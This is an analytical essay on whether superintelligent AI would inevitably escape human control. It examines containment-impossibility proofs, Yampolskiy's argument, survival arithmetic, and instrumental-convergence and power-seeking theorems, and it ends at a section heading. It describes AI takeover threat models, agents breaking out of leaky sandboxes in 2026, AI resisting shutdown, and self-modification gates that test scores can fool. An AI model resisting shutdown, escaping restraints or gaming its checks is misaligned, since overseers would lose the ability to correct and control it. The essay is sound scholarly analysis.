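# Would advanced AI inevitably escape human control, and should humans race to match its intelligence?

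## The argument in six steps

The AI control problem is whether people can keep authority over machines more intelligent than themselves. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed it since the early 1950s, but for most of that time they had no machine to test their ideas on. A common answer is that control must fail because a sufficiently intelligent machine will get around any limit set by its less intelligent makers, and will then take their place. Some people who accept this also advise humans to raise their own intelligence fast enough to keep up.

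Holders of the view tend to explain it with a comparison. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, asked an audience in Toronto in November 2026 how a human could supervise a far more intelligent system. He likened it to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, used chimpanzees to describe a similar gap in intelligence. He told The Economist in July 2026 that "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

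These pictures run several claims together. Pulled apart, the argument has six premises:

1. AI will far exceed human intelligence.
2. It will have goals that human restraints obstruct.
3. Greater intelligence is enough to remove the restraints.
4. Once free, the AI displaces humans.
5. Only parity with AI protects humans.
6. Humans can reach parity in time.

Premises 1 to 4 make a prediction, and premises 5 and 6 turn it into advice to race. Someone can believe the prediction and reject the advice. The prediction also requires all four premises to be true. If someone gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That would be an alarming risk, but people wouldn't normally call it inevitable.

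### What each premise claims

A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Such a system could argue better than the best lawyers and plan better than the best generals, so a program that only beats grandmasters at chess does not qualify. Premise 1 is that such systems are coming.

Premise 2 concerns what advanced AI systems will want. A *restraint* is any limit humans place on an AI system, such as a sealed test environment, an off switch, a rule or a trained disposition. For example, a coding agent might be confined to a computer with no internet connection. A system's goals might conflict with a restraint because its makers failed at *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. An aligned coding assistant told to make a failing test pass fixes the bug without changing the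 test. Hinton worried in Toronto that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want", and that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended.

The collision could also happen with an innocent goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system built to cure malaria and a system built to sell shoes would both fail if somebody unplugged them, so both have a reason to avoid it. Designers would prefer *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting. A corrigible cleaning robot stops when its owner presses the button, even with the floor half done. Premise 2 does not require every AI system to lack this property, because if many companies run very capable systems, one without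 it may be enough to cause the collision.

The *capability gap* is how far an AI system's abilities exceed those of the people or systems overseeing it. The gap is wide, for example, when a system writes a program in an hour that its reviewers need a month to understand. According to premise 3, a wide enough gap defeats any restraint, however well people build it. This is a much stronger claim than that AI systems sometimes escape. An *escape* is an AI system acting outside a restraint in a way its makers did not permit, whether or not they can still stop it. An agent that finds a route from its test environment to the open internet has escaped, even if an engineer shuts it down ten minutes later. Premise 3 could be false even if escapes were frequent, because a system with limited abilities can escape a badly built restraint.

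*Displacement* means humans losing their deciding role over the future, through force, competition or voluntary handover. A parliament that let an AI system write every budget until no one else knew how would lose that role without any violence. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agree that humans should retain authority over society's future, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026). They differ on whether people could surrender that authority or find it impossible to exercise. Handover doesn't require an AI to escape, so it could happen even if premises 2 and 3 were both false. The 66% in the sum above therefore covers only one route to displacement.

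The advice to race rests on *parity*, which means that humans are able enough, relative to AI, to understand and check what it does. For example, engineers have parity with a new system if they can read its plan closely enough to spot the harmful step. The proposed way to keep parity is *intelligence augmentation*, or raising human cognitive ability with tools, implants, drugs or genetics. An example would be a memory implant that let a doctor recall every paper she had ever read. But people could in principle also preserve parity by limiting AI's abilities, so the conclusion that humans must race depends on a further assumption, usually unstated, that nobody can slow AI's progress.

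### Three readings of "inevitable"

If "AI will inevitably escape" is a claim of logical necessity, it means that no possible superintelligence would stay under control, just as no prime number can be the largest. This claim is so strong that a single coherent design for a controllable superintelligence would refute it, even a design that no company would ever build.

A forecaster who calls escape inevitable more often means that it is nearly certain once such a system exists. On this reading, a controllable superintelligence is possible, but the ones people build will almost surely escape. The relevant empirical evidence is how well restraints have held so far, how the systems behave in tests, and what pressures their builders face.

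On the weakest reading, loss of control is likely unless people do something specific, such as pausing development or solving alignment first. "Inevitable" is a poor word for this conditional claim, though people who start from it often end up using that word. If escape is logically necessary or near-certain, the only safe course is not to build advanced AI, whereas the conditional reading shifts the focus to what people could do to prevent it.

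Writers also use "inevitable" to make two different claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. Some mean that competition between companies and states makes the building of superintelligence unstoppable. Others are talking about the machine itself, and mean that nobody could stop a superintelligence from escaping.

### From Turing to Hawking

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He was less sure in a radio talk that same year, allowing that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even then, he thought, humans, as a species, would feel greatly humbled.

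The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism behind premise 1. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. As Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote him in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition leaves premise 2 open. Good argued for speed in his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, whose abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

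In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. He also considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, in which case, he wrote, the main hope for explosive progress in science and art would lie with "specially bred men and women". Proponents of the later argument instead want such people as protection against machines that succeed.

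*The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), brings all the pieces together. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, "helpful advice" to the jailers would incidentally open the door. At that ratio, a year of thought for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds of the jailers' time.

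Vinge made a different kind of argument against building rules into the machine. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous versions without them. This argument depends on people preferring to win over keeping the rules in place, and doesn't show that a superintelligence could break them. He made the same point about bans, which he thought merely ensure that someone else gets the technology first. Much of Vinge's case therefore rests on the claim that humans cannot coordinate, even where it seems to be about the power of intelligence.

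In the same essay, Vinge proposed an alternative he called "Intelligence Amplification", which ranged from human-computer chess teams to direct links into the brain. He thought this an easier road to superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He had hoped it would also prove safer but admitted that he could not show this, which leaves his position far from premise 5. Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from nothing might turn out more benign than an enhanced person. One of his reviewers warned that enhancing individuals could create "a rather sinister elite".

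The call for genetic enhancement in premise 6 is usually attributed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, but this is only half right. In September 2001 The Independent reported, from an interview in the German magazine *Focus*, that he wanted humans to use genetic engineering so that computers would not overtake them. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) then published his original English words. Hawking did think genetic engineering could "improve the human race", but he called it slow, because people must wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. On his figures, computers would double twelve times, a factor of 4,096, before the first engineered generation grew up. He said the urgent need was for a direct connection between brain and computer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already questioned premise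 6 in response to the misreported version, calling the genetic route "absurdly slow", and he said the corrected words were closer to his own thinking. Hawking made the same point about slowness in a later interview with the Financial Times, which Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* summarises.

### Who holds which premise in 2026

Musk comes closest to holding the whole prediction. He told The Economist that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years and that humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten. He added that he could not stop AI's progress even if he wanted to. He still thinks the most likely outcome is "amazing abundance". When the interviewer reminded him of his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that robots would wipe out humanity, he answered only that the risk is not zero.

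The five-year figure is, in his own word, a guess, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that his optimism conveniently serves the interests of a man who sells AI and robots. His proposals also fit badly with his fatalism. He wants leading labs, Chinese ones included, to inspect each other's new models for a week or two before release. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, gives his reason: competitors can judge a model's dangers better than officials who lack the technical understanding. An inspection like that is only worth the trouble if what people do before release still makes a difference. Musk talks about near-certainty, then, but his policy suits the conditional reading better. (He also backs brain implants, through his company Neuralink.)

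Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, openly holds the conditional reading. He gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, the Toronto series that Hinton hosts. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his description of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano sees a high risk of this displacement by force within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

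A week later, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast, Christiano gave shorter-range numbers. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. If companies don't slow down, he thinks superintelligence is about one-third likely to arrive in that time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Dividing the first number by the second suggests about a 30% chance of takeover, given superintelligence. This estimate is crude, because a system that arrived in the eleventh month would have little time to take over within the year, and Christiano also said the risk is significantly higher than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Still, his numbers don't easily support the view that a superintelligence would almost surely win. As a remedy, he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, rather than humans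 to augment their intelligence. The pause would last until the companies' security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take months at least.

In Toronto, Hinton was more guarded than his analogy suggests. He said there are "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, which concedes that there are some. He also said that nobody yet knows how to ensure control, which leaves open the possibility that someone will find out.

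The best-known doubter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He accepts premise 1 in the long run. "We will have superintelligence, no doubt", he told a conference in India in February 2026, though not through large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He disputes premise 2. In ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he says humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and machines will want to only if people hardwire that desire. He has elsewhere compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than the politician but mostly don't want the job.

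This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings a lust for power, but a weaker reply to instrumental convergence, which requires only an agent with a task and an obstacle. LeCun's own account of the 2026 breakouts seems to allow for that. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in leaky, badly designed sandboxes (sealed test environments). If so, obedient systems still got past a restraint to finish their work, which is a mild form of premise 2. His account is a stronger objection to premise 3, because escaping a leaky sandbox is poor evidence that intelligence is enough to escape a sound one.

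LeCun also denies that a takeover could come suddenly. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no system will appear overnight with the power to rule people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, with mathematics and software as exceptions. Those exceptions are large, and Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month as one reason his own estimate of the risk changed.

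Musk, Christiano and LeCun all expect superintelligence at some point or think it may be close, so most of their disagreement falls on the other premises. Different evidence bears on each:

| Case | Premise | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained | 3, read as logical necessity | Whether any procedure can guarantee containment |
| Theorems about shutdown | 2 | Whether a goal-directed agent has reason to resist the off switch |
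| Gorillas, infants and horses | 3 and 4 | Whether the more intelligent party always displaces the other |
| Shutdown tests and the breakouts of 2026 | 2 and 3 | Whether real systems get past restraints, and whether intelligence is the reason |
| Measurements of oversight | 3 and 5 | How quickly checks weaken as the capability gap grows |
| Brain implants | 6 | Whether a link to a computer makes people able enough to check AI |
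| Embryo selection and gene editing | 6 | Whether genetic gains are large enough and soon enough |
| Halting or capping AI | 1 and 5 | Whether people can hold AI back instead of catching up with it |

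## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

A mathematical proof would settle premise 3, that a wide enough capability gap defeats any restraint. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The mathematics is correct and short enough to follow in full, but it proves much less than that escape is logically inevitable. The Max Planck Society gave the public that stronger reading in a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

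### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. At each step it follows a rule that depends only on its state and the symbol under the head. For example, if the machine is in state 3 and reads a 0, it might write a 1, move right and switch to state 5. Another rule might make the machine stop.

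As far as anyone knows, a machine like this can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Turing also showed that a *universal* machine can read a description of any other machine from its tape and imitate it. Ordinary programming languages have the same power, so results about Turing machines apply to everyday software.

The *halting problem* is to work out whether a given program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Running the program can show that it finishes, but not that it runs for ever, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that needs only a few lines of code. The program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program halts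 exactly when the conjecture is false. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and there is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run for ever. Suppose a program D could do this and always finish. We could then write a program G that takes a program's code as input, uses D to check whether that program halts when run on its own code, and does the opposite. If D outputs "halts", G loops for ever; if D outputs "runs for ever", G stops. When G is run on its own code, D is wrong about G whichever answer it gives, so D cannot exist. Making D more sophisticated doesn't help, because G contains a copy of D.

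### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D and returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans. (This D is not the halting-checker above.) A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm and lets the program run only if the answer is "false". They call a machine containable if a control strategy blocks it whenever harm is predictable and allows it otherwise, so a controller that blocked everything would not meet the definition.

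They then construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any Turing machine T with an input I and does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step harms nobody, since T only manipulates symbols. The second step happens only if the first one finishes, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a perfect Harm function could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts on I, without running HaltHarm. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so a perfect Harm function cannot exist.

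To connect this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues separately assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to imitate a universal Turing machine, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. The machine could then run any version of HaltHarm, so they conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

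### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The theorem is about a checker that gets every program right. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. CSER replies that engineers care about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

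One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports the critics, because it shows that people can settle whether particular machines halt without solving the general problem. The example is *busy beavers*, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. When they wrote, every attempt to prove that about 40 five-state machines never halt had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the whole five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, and the six-state case is far harder. The six-state record-holder the paper cites runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

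The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that refuses every program it cannot verify. Such a checker will turn away some harmless programs, but it will never let a harmful one through. Operating systems already use one, called eBPF, that admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. In another scheme, proof-carrying code, every program must come with a proof that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle tried cautious methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. They settled the safety of 98.2% of the programs and were never wrong.

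A reliable safety checker must reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that looks for its own safety certificate and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one. A reliable checker can never issue that certificate, so the program never acts, and the checker has to refuse it even though it is safe. Losing that program doesn't matter, but a cautious checker also turns away useful ones, and this problem probably grows with complexity. Among tiny artificial machines that Pérez-Acle could classify completely, the crudest safe list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A company that waited for proof might also lose to one that didn't, which was Vinge's worry about strict rules.

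The word "contained" in the paper's title is also misleading. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people have already confined a superintelligence perfectly, then ask whether experts could verify that it is safe to release. Their result therefore limits prediction before release and doesn't show that the machine would escape. A sandbox that blocks a forbidden action when a program attempts it doesn't need to predict anything. Pérez-Acle proves that monitoring a program catches every violation of a fixed prohibition, although no amount of monitoring can confirm that every safe program is safe. But someone has to be able to specify the forbidden action, which is easy for "never open the safe" but not for "never talk a guard into opening it." The breakouts of 2026 are better evidence of how real sandboxes perform than any theorem.

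### Where intelligence enters the proof

The proof does not show that a superintelligence must escape, because it applies equally to unintelligent programs. HaltHarm, the program used in the proof, needs only a harmful routine and the ability to run arbitrary code, and a very unintelligent program can have both. A web browser runs whatever code a page sends it, so no checker can correctly classify every possible page, but that does not mean a browser tab must escape human control.

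Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge part of this, pointing out that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet none has. They doubt that this practical safety carries over to superintelligence, and they admit that computability theory cannot settle the matter. Yuan (2021) reports Alfonseca asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. Surely it isn't, but that doesn't mean every prisoner escapes.

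The same point undercuts the advice to race. The limit applies to every checker, including an enhanced human or a second superintelligence, so if the theorem were the reason control fails, matching AI's intelligence would not fix the problem.

### The reply from practice

Defenders of the theorem have a stronger case in practice than in principle. Engineers verify programs that are small or designed to be verifiable. A large learned system consists of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody wrote down its logic. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted in this way. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. That reply is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run their own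 code. CSER did concede that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

Neural networks are unverifiable in practice even without the halting problem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a standard network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so it always halts. In principle, someone could therefore test every input, but there are 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. A message of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits, so there are roughly 10³⁰¹ messages to test, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

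Pérez-Acle considers checkers that only need to predict what a program does within a time limit, and even these have no general shortcut. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program for the full time limit.

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some harmful prompts will get past any set of filters on a language model. Vassilev is surely right that nobody could test every prompt that fits into a modern model, but his proof looks unconvincing. Its unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would block all the harmful ones.

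Melo and colleagues propose a way around verification in which a second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The combined system then provably never releases an output the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the network inside. But the judge can be hard to write. A rule that a probability must lie between 0 and 1 is trivial to program, whereas nobody knows how to program "harms no one". Melo and colleagues also suggest building AI from parts and operations already proved to have the desired property, which avoids checking an arbitrary finished system but still requires a definition of that property.

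So the reply from practice establishes that nobody can currently prove a large general AI system safe. It doesn't establish that such a system will escape, because an unproved program may be harmless. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and found that only 1.6% ever broke the rule. Among the programs whose behaviour he could determine, a 128-step test caught every one that did. He describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical" because it appears when someone writes a program to defeat the checker. A superintelligence might well do that, but only if it wants something the checker would block, which is premise 2.

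### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest case for impossibility. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concludes that the control problem has no solution and that people can at best hope for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, but writes that there is no partial safety where extinction is possible. He also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that one counterexample would refute the claim that safe AI is theoretically impossible.

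Yampolskiy's best-known argument is that control would have to last indefinitely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares this to building a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would need to have no bugs on the first try, and then none "for a hundred years or more". People can keep up for a while, he says, but not forever. He adds that defenders have to protect an infinite surface while attackers need only one hole, and that extinction allows no second attempt. Fridman introduces him by saying that he puts the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 99.99% or higher. The notes to a 2026 interview, The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, describe his figure of 99% as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast".

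Yampolskiy's argument relies heavily on a weak comparison with perpetual motion. Physicists reject every perpetual motion machine without looking at the design because all such machines violate conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics. Nobody has found a law that safe AI would have to violate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks his reasoning into its premises and classes the comparison as a definition, not a fact or a causal claim. It also supplies a premise he leaves unstated, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. This is true, but most bugs are harmless, and his argument depends only on those that lead to an irreversible loss of control.

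### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Without the analogy, Yampolskiy's argument is that a small risk, repeated for long enough, becomes a certainty. This can be checked with arithmetic. Let r₁ be the chance of an irreversible loss of control in the first year, r₂ the chance in the second year if the first went well, and so on. The chance of getting through n years is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) … (1 − rₙ).

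If the risk is 1% every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. If the risk instead starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of survival levels off near 82%.

| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Constant 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 0 |
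| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3 … | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

If each yearly risk is below 1, the chance of long-run survival is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite number. The chance of surviving a year with risk r is 1 − r, which is never larger than e⁻ʳ. The chance of surviving every year is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year total less than one half, so the chance of any later failure is also below one half. The earlier years multiply the chance of survival by a finite number of positive factors, so it stays above zero.

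In the halving example, the risks are 10% in the first decade, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, and the total never passes 20%. The third row of the table shows that a falling risk is not always enough to ensure a lasting chance of survival. Its risks shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the chance of survival also falls towards zero. That chance is still about 87% after a million years, however, so even where Yampolskiy is right about "indefinitely", he may be wrong about any period people care about. Humanity without AI would also be certain to die out eventually if it faced a constant yearly risk of extinction from asteroids.

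His own estimate requires much more than a small persistent risk. Fridman asked him about the next hundred years, and for the chance of destruction in that time to reach 99.99%, the yearly risk would have to be about 8.8% if it stayed constant. The risk might be that high, but the impossibility of perfect safety doesn't imply that it is.

### Could the risk keep falling?

The containment proof does not rule out humanity surviving indefinitely. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, was later published in a journal with an added concession that, in the best case, people must live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. If the rate really can be made as small as people like, they could accept a 0.5% risk in the first year, 0.25% in the second, and keep halving it. The total would never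 exceed 1%, so the chance of survival would stay above 99% for ever, even though no single year would be perfectly safe.

This schedule is hard to meet, however. *designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Yampolskiy in 2024 describing the goal as a guarantee that each new version of a system is "just as safe" as the last. By the arithmetic above, that isn't enough, because equally safe versions keep the yearly risk constant and the probability of survival still approaches zero. Growth in the use of AI makes the schedule even harder to meet. If the number of risky decisions doubles every year, the error rate per decision has to more than halve every year for the total risk to fall.

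Self-improving systems are the hardest case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate on a system's proposed changes to itself can both reject every change that isn't an improvement and accept every one that is. This is because a change can be written to depend on the gate's decision, so that it is good if rejected and bad if accepted. Limiting the tests to a fixed length restores the guarantees, but only for the score on those tests. The paper constructs a chain of approved updates in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls. Developers who relied on such a gate could believe their yearly risk was shrinking while it grew. A gate that rejects anything doubtful is still possible, but it slows improvement.

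In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change to itself. He infers that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a safety certificate. Safety and generality look incompatible here mostly because he calls such systems "narrow". A model that can write, plan and do mathematics keeps those abilities when its developer stops updating it. The practical lesson is that changes are dangerous and need checking one at a time.

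Outside mathematics, the question is whether people can learn from failures. Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of LeCun, who expects gradual development in which countermeasures follow each new danger. They find that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. The answers to those two questions largely determine how the yearly risk changes. If most failures are escapes that engineers can stop, they can learn from each one what to repair and the risk can drop quickly, but they can't learn from a first serious failure that is final.

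A long run without failures is also evidence that a design is sound. Suppose a design is equally likely to be sound, with no risk of failure, or flawed, with a 2% chance of failing each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, the same as in the constant case, but the chance of surviving a century is about 57% instead of 37%, and it never drops below 50%. Anyone who saw the design last that long should be about 88% confident that it is sound and should put the next year's risk at about 0.2%. This reasoning only works if the system running in year 100 is much the same as the one in year 1, so a developer who replaces its models every few months has to start the count again each time.

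## Theorems on whether a goal-directed agent resists being switched off

A program that nobody can verify is dangerous only if it pursues something its makers would block, which is premise 2. Instrumental convergence would give it a reason to resist being switched off, even without the hardwired urge to dominate that LeCun has in mind. The mathematics behind this thesis holds up well for an agent that cares only about one fixed goal, but it is much less clear that training produces such agents. Still, every design so far for removing an agent's reason to resist shutdown has a known flaw.

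### The chess robot

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess can't play after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. By a "drive" he means a tendency that will appear unless designers counteract it, and he offered the argument as a reason for careful design.

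The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He lists five subgoals that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If both claims are true, people can guess much of what a superintelligence will do to achieve its final goal, even though they can't guess the goal itself. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

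Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out a gap in this reasoning, which is that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, Gallow says that becoming a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't willing to devote his life to it. The argument works so well for the chess robot because it has nothing except chess to weigh against survival.

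### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, and in each one it picks an action that takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A *reward function* gives every state a number for how much the agent gains from being there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, and an *optimal* policy collects the most reward over time. The results also depend on how much the agent discounts future reward. Those about shutdown concern very patient agents, which care about their average reward in the long run.

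A toy example illustrates most of the idea. Suppose a robot faces four doors. One leads to shutdown and the others to a library, a workshop and a garden, and the robot stays forever in whichever place it chooses. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw the reward for each place independently from the same distribution. The optimal policy is to go wherever the reward is highest. Each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for three quarters of reward functions. With 99 other places instead of three, the figure would be 99%.

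Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rather than drawing one at random, and count the ways of shuffling its values among the states. Four different values can be assigned to four states in 24 ways. Six put the highest value on shutdown and 18 put it elsewhere, so the agent again avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases. Their general theorem covers far more complicated environments but gives a weaker guarantee. If a patient agent can reach at least one other state where it can stay permanently, at least as many shuffles favour ending up outside shutdown as favour ending up in it. Their example is a position in the video game Pac-Man where turning left lets a ghost kill the player and end the game, while other moves keep thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score.

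They also define *power* as an agent's ability to get what it wants, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets 1/2 on average, because shutdown is its only option. An agent that can choose between two permanent states can pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. In this sense, staying on gives an agent more power than shutdown does.

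These theorems apply to perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely, and no real system meets these conditions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal agents. But no one has proved that humans would lose control. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, and they acknowledge that nobody yet understands formally when one agent's power-seeking disempowers others.

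Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer went further in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), modelling intelligence itself as keeping future options open. Their simulated agent has no task. It moves towards states from which the greatest variety of futures is possible, which is enough to make a cart balance a pole, since a fallen pole can reach fewer positions. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in The New Yorker that intelligent creatures close off options all the time, as when an ape eats a grape it likes or people get married. This criticism applies less to the agents Turner and colleagues describe, which keep options open only until they can reach the state they value most.

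### Are goals drawn at random?

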